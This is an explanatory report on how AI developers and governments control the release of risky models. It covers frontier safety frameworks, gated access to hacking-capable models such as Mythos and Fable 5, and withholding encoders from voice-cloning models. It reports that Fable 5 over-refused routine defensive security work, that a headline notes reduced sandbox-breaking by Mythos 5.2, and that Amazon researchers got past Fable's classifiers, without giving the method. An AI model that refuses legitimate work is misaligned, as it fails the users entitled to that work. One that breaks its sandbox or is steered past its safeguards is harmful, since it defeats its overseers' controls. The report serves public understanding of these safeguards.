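OpenAI's main threshold depends on what a model enables people to do, regardless of what the strongest rival model can do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide. A downloadable model at High could hardly meet that condition, so it mattered that the altered gpt-oss stayed below that level.

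According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now reviews a model earlier, before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. It requires a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. It had also paused internal training to meet its safety standards.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 had a more direct rule. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of a set of catastrophic scenarios, such as a chemical attack, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a small research team. If the model would uniquely enable such a scenario, Meta would stop developing it. The word "uniquely" implies a comparison with existing tools, much like DeepSeek's tiers. Meta compared how much the model and existing tools would help with a specific attack, whereas DeepSeek first compares models' test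 results.

The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. For models that reach these levels, it calls for security measures to keep outsiders from stealing the weights and for measures to limit misuse of the deployed model. Publishing the weights of such a model would defeat both. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

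Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so its rules mainly cover theft, hosted access and the training of new models. It can limit a powerful model to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview. In autumn 2026 it delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

Safety is only one reason to keep weights private. Alibaba introduced its flagship Qwen model in autumn 2026 without publishing the weights, then released a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, at the start of December. Selling hosted access to the strongest model while giving away smaller ones is also a common way to make money. Alibaba does consider safety, since both it and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models before publishing weights. DeepSeek's policy limits what the company may publish, but its tiers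 don't require it to publish a model that passes.

### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models above that threshold must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

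The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. The European Union (2025) says providers can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply. Companies that sign it commit to writing a safety framework and to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

The Code also explains the purpose of a safety margin in more detail than DeepSeek's policy does. A signatory's margin must allow for improvements in the model's capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and people getting round the safeguards. All three are more likely with published weights, which supports the wider margin that Tse and colleagues recommend for them. If DeepSeek recorded its L3 margins under those headings, its committee would at least know what each margin was meant to allow for.

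DeepSeek's risk areas closely match the Code's, which are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The policy's wording on model theft is also similar. This suggests that DeepSeek wrote the policy partly with European rules in mind, though the overlap could also come from vocabulary common in the field.

The Code has its own version of the L1 exemption. Signatories need not apply its security commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. As a result, one company's decision to publish weights can lower the protection that European rules expect of others.

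The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order can end access to a hosted model within hours, but once weights are published it can only stop the provider from distributing more copies. European enforcement therefore works much better before weights are released than after.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the process but lets the developer decide whether to publish weights. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how those assessments affect the decision to deploy a model, and they must publish a report when they deploy a new one. The law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so it covers open weights as well as hosted services. New York's RAISE Act brings in similar duties in January 2027. Neither law names a level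 of capability at which a developer must keep weights private. Both make it harder for developers to abandon their own rules quietly, since they can face penalties for ignoring a framework they have published.

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government not restrict open weights at that time, but gather evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and its threshold for closed models would have risen as stronger open-weight models appeared. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

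### What academic authors have to answer

Many of the models researchers publish come from university groups with no safety committee and far less computing power than the companies above. The conferences where these groups present their work provide one of the few checks on them. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires every paper to include a checklist. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet.

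Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. The guidelines suggest usage rules, restricted access or safety filters as possible safeguards. They say that effective safeguards are hard to provide, but that authors should make a good-faith effort. Answering no is not in itself a reason for rejection. The guidelines define "not applicable" as meaning that the paper "poses no such risks", and many authors repeat that phrase as their justification.

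The question is useful because authors answer it before publication, when they can still withhold something. But they judge for themselves whether their model has a high risk of misuse, usually without running the tests that DeepSeek or OpenAI would. A group that has never considered how someone could abuse its voice model can honestly answer "not applicable", and reviewers, whose main job is to judge the science, may have no reason to object.

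## How is a skill offered when it serves both attackers and defenders?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has to decide who may use the model, and for what. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had to decide this for models that were good at hacking. All three gave approved users more than they gave the public, but they chose those users differently and widened access at different speeds.

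### Finding, exploiting and patching

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an outsider can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. An attacker needs a vulnerability and a working exploit. The software's maker has to find the vulnerability, patch it and get users to install the patch.

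A software maker who finds a flaw first can fix it before anybody attacks, while a criminal who finds it first can use it until someone notices. Both search the same code for the same mistakes, so whoever hosts a model often can't tell their requests apart.

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search it independently. If attackers find *a* flaws and defenders find and patch *d*, attackers keep on average a × (1 − d/100). When each side finds 10, attackers keep 9. If only defenders get a tool that finds 80, attackers keep 2. If both sides get the tool, attackers keep 16, which is more than the 9 they kept when neither side had it. In practice, people who run the same model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. Attackers might then keep far fewer than 16, but only if defenders have already searched and patched, which is the argument for giving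 defenders a head start.

Exploits mostly help attackers, because a product's maker can fix a flaw without exploiting it. But a working exploit also proves that a suspected flaw is real, which helps makers decide what to fix first. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, also need exploits to do their job.

Patching is defensive, but once a patch is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Hospital equipment and factory controllers can go years without an update, so a model that writes exploits quickly makes slow patching more dangerous.

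Until recently, a shortage of skilled people limited both attackers and defenders. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first discovered a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and reported discoveries stayed in the single or double digits through most of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found over 500 such flaws.

### Anthropic's one model with two sets of safeguards

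Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of about 50 organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*.

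Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also expected competitors to catch up. In a draft announcement that became public by accident in March, it warned of a coming wave of models that would far outpace defenders (Fortune, 2026). In early June, it offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which first had to pass security checks (Business Today, 2026).

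On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. They are the same model at the same price, with different safeguards. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

Smaller models called classifiers check each request to Fable, and its answer, for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. If they detect any of these, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity block on Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry blocks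 lifted but the cybersecurity block in place, so a person trusted with one dangerous skill would not automatically get another.

Anthropic's classifiers block requests that look dangerous, along with a "safety margin" of probably harmless ones, so that fewer harmful requests get through (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

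The rarer attackers are, the more honest requests a wide margin blocks for each malicious one it catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 security requests arrive in a day and 100 come from attackers. A lenient setting blocks 90 of the attackers' requests and 500 honest ones. A strict setting blocks 99 of the attackers' requests and 10,000 honest ones. The strict setting therefore catches nine more malicious requests, but 9,500 more honest ones get their answers from the weaker model. This could be worthwhile if each of those nine requests might lead to an attack on a hospital, but not if they would only produce something that any search engine could find.

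### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. On that evidence, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion and ran the tests itself, but the claim is specific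 enough for others to check.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and described them as "extraordinarily strong."

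The suspension also cut off defenders who had started to rely on Mythos 5, and the government let some US organisations regain access before partners abroad did.

Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging such bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn the result into an attack, and how easily others can learn the method. It might have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one finding was.

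Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass of the safeguards, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to rule out such bypasses and aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can notice them first.

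### Results without the model

In August, Anthropic began offering some users Mythos's output without direct access to the model. Its security product, Claude Security, uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested patches. A person must approve each patch. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access poses the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model, whereas someone who receives only a patch cannot ask for an exploit.

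This is a sensible way to divide the skill by step, but an attacker who managed to scan somebody else's program would still benefit from a list of its unpatched flaws. Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own and offers it only on business plans, which reduces that risk without removing it.

In October, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program, through which security workers apply for looser safeguards. The program's tiers broadly separate defensive work from offensive work.

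| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

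All three tiers include recent Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence that applicants need. An individual shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company that tests other firms' security can qualify by belonging to a recognised professional body or by having a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. The program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and in every tier Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline.

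Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, kept the same division. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and considers the safeguards just as robust. Fable still refers blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

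### How much better was Mythos?

The case for these restrictions depends on how much Mythos could do that other models couldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and reaches different answers for exploiting flaws and for finding them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some early comparisons had put the two models level, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and both models were close to the maximum score on several tests. Harder tests then showed a gap between them. The version that Glasswing partners received completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in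 three out of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. They kept rising in June, when notable organisations published around 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

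Epoch AI gives two reasons to take that possibility seriously. First, the security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Second, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a program for transferring data whose maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. It also raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

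Firefox's security fixes help separate Mythos' effect from that of the work around it. Monthly fixes rose from 25 in January to 423 in April. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* notes that they had already reached about 65 in February and March, when the browser's developers combined better tools with Opus 4.6. The tools and Mythos both seem to have made a large difference.

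Later results are also consistent with a moderate gain in finding flaws. When Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which still saves defenders a lot of work. If that is right, restricting exploit-writing protects more than restricting the search for flaws. Fable 5 initially blocked both. Anthropic later let more people use Mythos to find and confirm flaws but kept exploit-writing for vetted teams, which fits the evidence better than blocking both.

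### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI relied more on checking identity. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, OpenAI announced it would expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

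Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had fine-tuned for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the model refused fewer legitimate requests and could analyse finished programs without their source code. OpenAI gave an example of how responses differ with the model's successor, GPT-5.5. If a user asked for an exploit for a known flaw, the ordinary version might decline and offer a tool that checks whether a system is affected, while an approved user would get a working demonstration.

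The two companies may have moved at different speeds partly because their models differ, since Epoch AI found a larger jump in Mythos Preview than in GPT-5.5. That explanation weakened in May, when outside tests suggested that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits (Axios, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026).

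Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially made it available only to vetted organisations in its Fairwind Program. They got it without the usual guardrails, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google also gave the US government early access.

| Developer | First users | How they qualified | How access widened |
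|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Mythos) | About 50 organisations, April | Anthropic selected them | About 200 partners in June; applications from other organisations and individuals by October |
| OpenAI (Trusted Access) | Individuals and a few organisations, February | Identity checks or partnership | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams from April, with more checks for higher tiers |
| Google (Argon) | Selected security partners, September | Google vetted the organisation | Paying developers and subscribers next, with no date at launch |

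Google's approach was the least selective of the three. Google built Argon for long software, legal and financial tasks, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, so a law firm had to wait because of a hacking ability it would never use. Anthropic avoided this with Fable by blocking the risky subjects and releasing everything else. But Fable's safeguards took Anthropic about two months of extra work after the first Mythos release, and a developer without reliable classifiers may have no better option than to hold back the whole model.

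### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet by keeping messages private and proving who sent them. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no affected algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers.

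A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. A maker can patch one program in days, but replacing an encryption method means changing every system that uses it, which can take years. The usual practice of publishing the details once a patch exists would give attackers a very long time to use them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

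The best argument for withholding the method of attack is that defenders can switch to the new standards without knowing it. Not naming the affected algorithms is harder to justify, because an organisation with thousands of systems would want to know which to replace first. Bitcoin users, for example, could not tell whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind their signatures. But naming an algorithm might show attackers where to look.

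Official warnings added to the uncertainty. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) also objects that knowledge of where the internet's protection fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

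According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied in a statement that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". That is a good reason to continue the research and tell defenders, but it also means that secrecy gives defenders only limited time. How much that time helps depends on how quickly everyone else switches to other cryptography.

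### Who is left out, and who gets in

Selecting users favours large organisations. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which had backed Anthropic, were among the first Glasswing partners. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks said in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) that giving a capability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry".

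Anthropic replies that it started with the software that the most people depend on. A fix to a popular browser or operating system protects millions of people who never use Mythos. But it does not protect a small company's own website, and early access gives partners that sell security products an advantage over their competitors. Anthropic has since added $35 million in credits for open-source security and opened Defense Access to individuals. Those steps address much of the complaint, but they came about six months after the first partners got access.

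Security workers also objected that Fable refused ordinary defensive work. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 passed routine tasks such as incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. The 5% average hides this problem because most users never ask about security, while a specialist may ask about little else. Anthropic had warned that it was being deliberately cautious, and the drop in blocks by November suggests that it has improved the classifiers. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the new setting blocks enough attackers, because the company hasn't given them comparable figures for the harmful requests that get through.

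Vetting can keep out legitimate users. Anthropic said of an earlier version of its program that it expected to wrongly decline some eligible applicants, and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. The rules for Red Team Access are hardest for newcomers to meet, since a small testing firm without professional accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Individuals can't apply for that tier.

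The opposite mistake is to approve someone dangerous. An identity check can't establish what a person intends, and a skilled criminal may have a clean record. OpenAI's identity checks therefore work mainly by making people traceable, which deters those who fear arrest more than it deters foreign governments. Monitoring can catch some of the people who aren't deterred. Anthropic keeps traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, but it exempts some organisations, so it has less to examine if somebody misuses one of their accounts.

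Approved users can also share their access or have it stolen, which gives someone else their looser safeguards. Google forbids Fairwind partners to resell or share their access. Anthropic requires separate approval before a security firm uses the program for clients, and does not yet allow products that let customers instruct the model themselves. It also makes participants replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December it will no longer accept long-lived keys for Defense Access, so a stolen key would stop working within days.

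## What happens when one part of a model is kept back?

Vetted access works only while the developer hosts the model. A developer who wants people to run a model on their own machines can publish most of its parts and keep one back. Several developers of speech models have done this since 2025, mainly to stop people from copying a particular person's voice. They usually withheld the encoder, which is small compared with the generator that produces the speech.

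### How a voice sample steers the speech

The encoder of Mistral's Voxtral TTS turns a short recording of the voice to be copied into 37 tokens per frame. It describes each frame with 292 numbers and replaces 256 of them, as a group, with the closest stored pattern, which gives one token for what the speaker is saying. It rounds each of the other 36 to give the tokens for the sound. This shrinks ten seconds of speech from 480 kilobytes to about 2.7.

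The generator's main network receives these tokens, then the text, and adds each finished frame of new speech to its input before predicting the next.

*Voxtral TTS* explains that the network learnt from its training examples to copy the voice, without being instructed to. Each example contained a voice sample, a text and a recording of that text, and Mistral's training software corrected the network only for its errors on the recording. The sample was the best available clue to how the recording would sound, so the network learnt to carry over whatever the sample revealed about the speaker.

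The generator's smaller network needs eight steps to turn random noise into the sound tokens for a frame. At every step it calculates a direction twice, once with the main network's signal, which reflects the sample and the text, and once without it. It then combines the two:

direction = v₀ + 1.2 × (v₁ − v₀)

Here v₁ is the direction with the signal and v₀ is the direction without it. A factor of 1 gives v₁, and 1.2 slightly exaggerates the signal's influence. Mistral's listeners found that with higher factors the speech followed the sample too closely and no longer picked up the mood of the text.

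The sample controls the accent and emotion of the speech as well as the pitch and tone of the voice. If the sample comes from a French speaker and the text is English, the model speaks English with a French accent. Voxtral TTS has no setting for emotions, so to get an angry reading Mistral supplies a sample in which the same speaker sounds angry.

Users need the encoder only to turn new recordings into tokens. Mistral supplies its preset voices as tokens, so the generator can use them as it would a new sample, and the decoder turns the result into sound. Without the encoder, a user cannot convert a recording of a neighbour or a politician into the tokens that go before the text, so only the preset voices work.

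This division separates misuse from legitimate use unusually well. Impersonating someone requires a new voice, while any pleasant voice will do for reading an article aloud or answering customers. The division does not prevent frauds that need no particular voice, such as a call from an invented bank employee.

### Three speech models without voice copying

Kyutai, a French research lab, published Kyutai TTS in July 2025. The model takes its voice from a ten-second sample, but Kyutai did not release the means of copying new voices, "to prevent abuse". Instead, it supplied hundreds of voices from existing speech collections and invited people to donate recordings of their own voices.

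ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its text-to-speech model MegaTTS 3 in 2025 but withheld the encoder, citing security. The encoder converts a voice recording into the codes the model needs to imitate that voice. ByteDance published ready-made codes for some voices. Researchers could also submit clips of up to 24 seconds, and the company would publish the codes after checking the clips for safety problems.

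Mistral followed with Voxtral TTS in March 2026. The table below gives the sizes of the separate parts of MegaTTS 3 and Voxtral TTS, and the total size of Kyutai TTS. The MegaTTS 3 sizes come from *MegaTTS3 on Ascend NPU* by m0_74196153, a user who adapted the model to Huawei's chips.

| System | Published parts, in weights | Kept back | Voices supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS | 1.6 billion in all | The means of copying a new voice | Hundreds |
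| MegaTTS 3 | Generator 459 million; decoder 256 million; network that sets the length of each sound 67 million; network that matches sounds to the recording 53 million; converter from spelling to sounds about 500 million | Encoder | Ready-made codes, with more on request |
| Voxtral TTS | Main network 3.4 billion; smaller network 390 million; decoder about 150 million | Encoder, about 150 million | 20 |

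The figures for Voxtral's encoder and decoder are estimates. Mistral says the two have 300 million weights together and describes them as symmetric, so each should have about half. By that estimate, Mistral kept back less than 4% of the system's weights.

ByteDance's queue is the most interesting of the three arrangements because people can get the encoder's results without having the encoder, much as Anthropic's security product provides patches without direct access to Mythos. Kyutai and Mistral both published scores for how closely their models match a sample, but outsiders cannot check such scores on new voices with the public files alone. ByteDance's queue helps with this problem because researchers can have a test set encoded.

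But a queue needs staff to check every clip, and it's hard to tell from a clip whether the speaker agreed to its use. ByteDance also planned to put the finished codes in the same public folder as the others. Every user of the model could then use any voice that passed the check, even though the check was meant to prevent impersonation. Donors to Kyutai's collection face the same exposure, but they chose to contribute their voices.

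### Did Mistral withhold the encoder for safety?

Mistral's release documents gave no reason for keeping part of the model back. The announcement offered "a model with several reference voices" as open weights. The model card directs anyone who wants another voice to the company's hosted studio, and the technical paper reports the release of the weights but doesn't mention that a part is missing. The omission was easy to overlook, and VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs* (2026) reported that the company was releasing the full weights.

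Humeau, a scientist on the project, gave Mistral's reason about a week later, when an audience member at a conference asked whether the encoder was open. Humeau said that the encoder was the only thing missing and that the company "just didn't want to give everybody the ability to clone any voice" (*Why TTS Models Now Look Like LLMs*, 2026). Humeau added that Mistral offered voice cloning only as a proprietary service for now.

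Mistral did have a safety reason, but one of its scientists gave it in reply to a question, and the company left it out of the documents that most users read. Withholding voice copying also made commercial sense. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) points out that the licence for Voxtral TTS forbids commercial use, which the licences for Mistral's earlier speech models allowed. Businesses therefore have to pay for the hosted version, at $0.016 per 1,000 characters. The ban would hardly deter fraudsters, so its purpose was revenue. Businesses will also pay to copy voices, and Humeau expects companies to choose a voice for their brand as carefully as they now choose the look of their website.

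Both motives lead to the same decision, and we can't tell them apart from the public evidence. It would help to know how Mistral runs its hosted service. Mistral advertises that the service can copy a voice from a sample as short as three seconds, and a 500-character message costs less than a cent. Keeping the encoder on its own servers protects people from impersonation only if Mistral checks whose voice a customer uploads, or at least notices abuse and closes accounts. Its launch announcement invited people to record a voice in the studio but described no such check. Mistral may well have one, but the safety argument for withholding the encoder would be more convincing if the company explained how the check works.

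Mistral's documentation lists *Voxtral TTS* as deprecated since 31 October 2026, but Mistral still offers preset or copied voices through the model's replacement, Voxtral Mini TTS 3.

### Withdrawing a part after publication

Microsoft published the code for its speech model VibeVoice in August 2025 with voice copying intact, and withdrew it eleven days later. By then other people had copies. Microsoft removed much more than the encoder Mistral left out, but achieved less, because a part can be withheld only before anyone has downloaded it.

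Microsoft first tried publishing everything, but its later practice suggests it drew the same conclusion. In December 2025 it published a smaller VibeVoice model for live speech and supplied the voices only in encoded form, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Users who wanted a different voice had to contact the team. This arrangement is essentially the same as Kyutai's.

### When outsiders can rebuild a missing part

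Outsiders have reportedly restored voice copying in Voxtral TTS. It's less clear whether anybody has done the same for MegaTTS 3.

Withholding a model's encoder is weak protection because the published parts determine what the encoder has to do. Suppose a company invents a new music notation. It sells a machine that plays the notation but keeps secret the machine that transcribes live performances into it. Buyers can find out how every mark sounds, so they know exactly what the secret machine does, which is to write the marks that will sound like the performance. Building a substitute still takes skill, but they can check their results by ear.

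In the same way, a published speech decoder reveals what the encoder's code means, and a better decoder reveals more. ByteDance says the encoder and decoder of MegaTTS 3 can compress speech to 25 frames a second and rebuild it almost without loss. That accuracy makes the published model good, but it also leaves little doubt about what the missing encoder would produce for a given recording.

The encoder also contains little of the model's ability to copy voices. The generator, whose weights Mistral published, can continue in any voice, with its accent and rhythm, and the encoder only supplies the sample. If Mistral had trained the public generator only on the 20 preset voices, a rebuilt encoder would have been much less useful, though the generator would probably have been worse at natural speech too.

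If a developer withholds the generator instead, outsiders can use the encoder and decoder to turn sound into a compact code and play it back, but these parts contain very little about which sounds should follow one another when a person reads a sentence. A generator learns that from large amounts of speech. The American company Zyphra trained its ZONOS2 model on more than six million hours of audio, up from about 200,000 hours for its predecessor. An outsider would need data and computing on a similar scale to build a generator of similar quality. OpenAI withheld the generator of its image model DALL-E in 2021, publishing only the encoder and decoder.

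A missing part therefore protects well when it holds information that outsiders can't get from the published parts or from anywhere else. Its size is a poor guide, since a small part could hold rare information and a large one could be generic. The code missing from DialoGPT was easy to replace because it was generic. The same would apply to a speech model's encoder if the model used somebody else's public codec, which is the pair of encoder and decoder that compresses sound. ZONOS2 uses a codec that the audio company Descript had already published, so Zyphra would have gained no protection by leaving out the encoder. Mistral trained its own codec from scratch, so at least nobody could download the missing encoder elsewhere on the day of release.

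#### Chameleon

Sometimes a developer disables a function without removing any part of the model that performs it. In June 2024 Meta released two versions of Chameleon for research, with 7 billion and 34 billion weights. Chameleon turns a picture into 1,024 tokens from a list of 8,192 and mixes them with the tokens for words, so one network can read and produce both text and pictures. Meta said risks remained and it was not releasing image generation for the time being. The public versions accept pictures but reply only in text.

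Outside researchers restored the image output within weeks.

Meta's approach gave less protection than leaving out an encoder. Chameleon reads images using the same tokens it would use to generate them, and it had learnt during training to predict image tokens as well as words. Meta could not delete that knowledge without damaging the model's ability to understand images, which was one of the main reasons for publishing it. The published weights therefore still contained most of what is needed to generate images.

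#### AlphaMissense

DeepMind kept back much more of AlphaMissense in September 2023. The system estimates whether a missense variant, a change of one letter in a gene that swaps one building block of a protein for another, is likely to cause disease. A person carries thousands of these variants, most of them harmless, so doctors looking for the cause of a rare disease need to know which to examine first. DeepMind published predictions for all 71 million possible missense variants in human genes, with 89% classified as either likely harmful or likely harmless. It also published the code as a reference for other researchers but kept back the trained weights, reportedly to prevent unsafe uses.

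For most doctors the table is nearly as good as the model, because the number of possible single changes in human proteins is large but finite, so DeepMind could compute the results in advance. A preset voice is also a published output, which the encoder produced from one recording. Voxtral's 20 preset voices cover hardly any of the people whose voices someone might want, which is the purpose of the restriction, but they are enough for a user who doesn't need a particular voice.

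The table and the code do not show what the AlphaMissense weights would predict for cases outside the table, such as several changes at once or proteins from other species. To get those predictions, outsiders would have to train a similar system. That is harder than replacing a speech encoder but feasible for a well-equipped laboratory, because DeepMind published the method and had earlier released the weights of AlphaFold, on which it based AlphaMissense. Withholding the weights hinders researchers who study animal diseases or design proteins, because the table does not cover their questions.

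Publishing a model's answers instead of the full model works when the useful questions can be listed beforehand and most of the dangerous ones are not on the list. Few systems meet both conditions. Nobody could publish every useful reply from a language model, or a recording of every sentence a company will want read aloud, so speech developers have to publish the generator if they want people to run the system themselves.

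### Open voice copying in the same year

Two months before Voxtral TTS appeared, Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen3-TTS with its encoder included. The model copies a voice from three seconds of speech, and its licence allows commercial use. The larger version is a 4.54-gigabyte download and the smaller one is 2.52 gigabytes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, tested it in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced* by reading a web page aloud and having the model read Qwen's announcement in the copied voice. He concluded that anyone with a modest graphics chip could now copy a voice, as could anyone with a web browser, since a free demonstration ran online.

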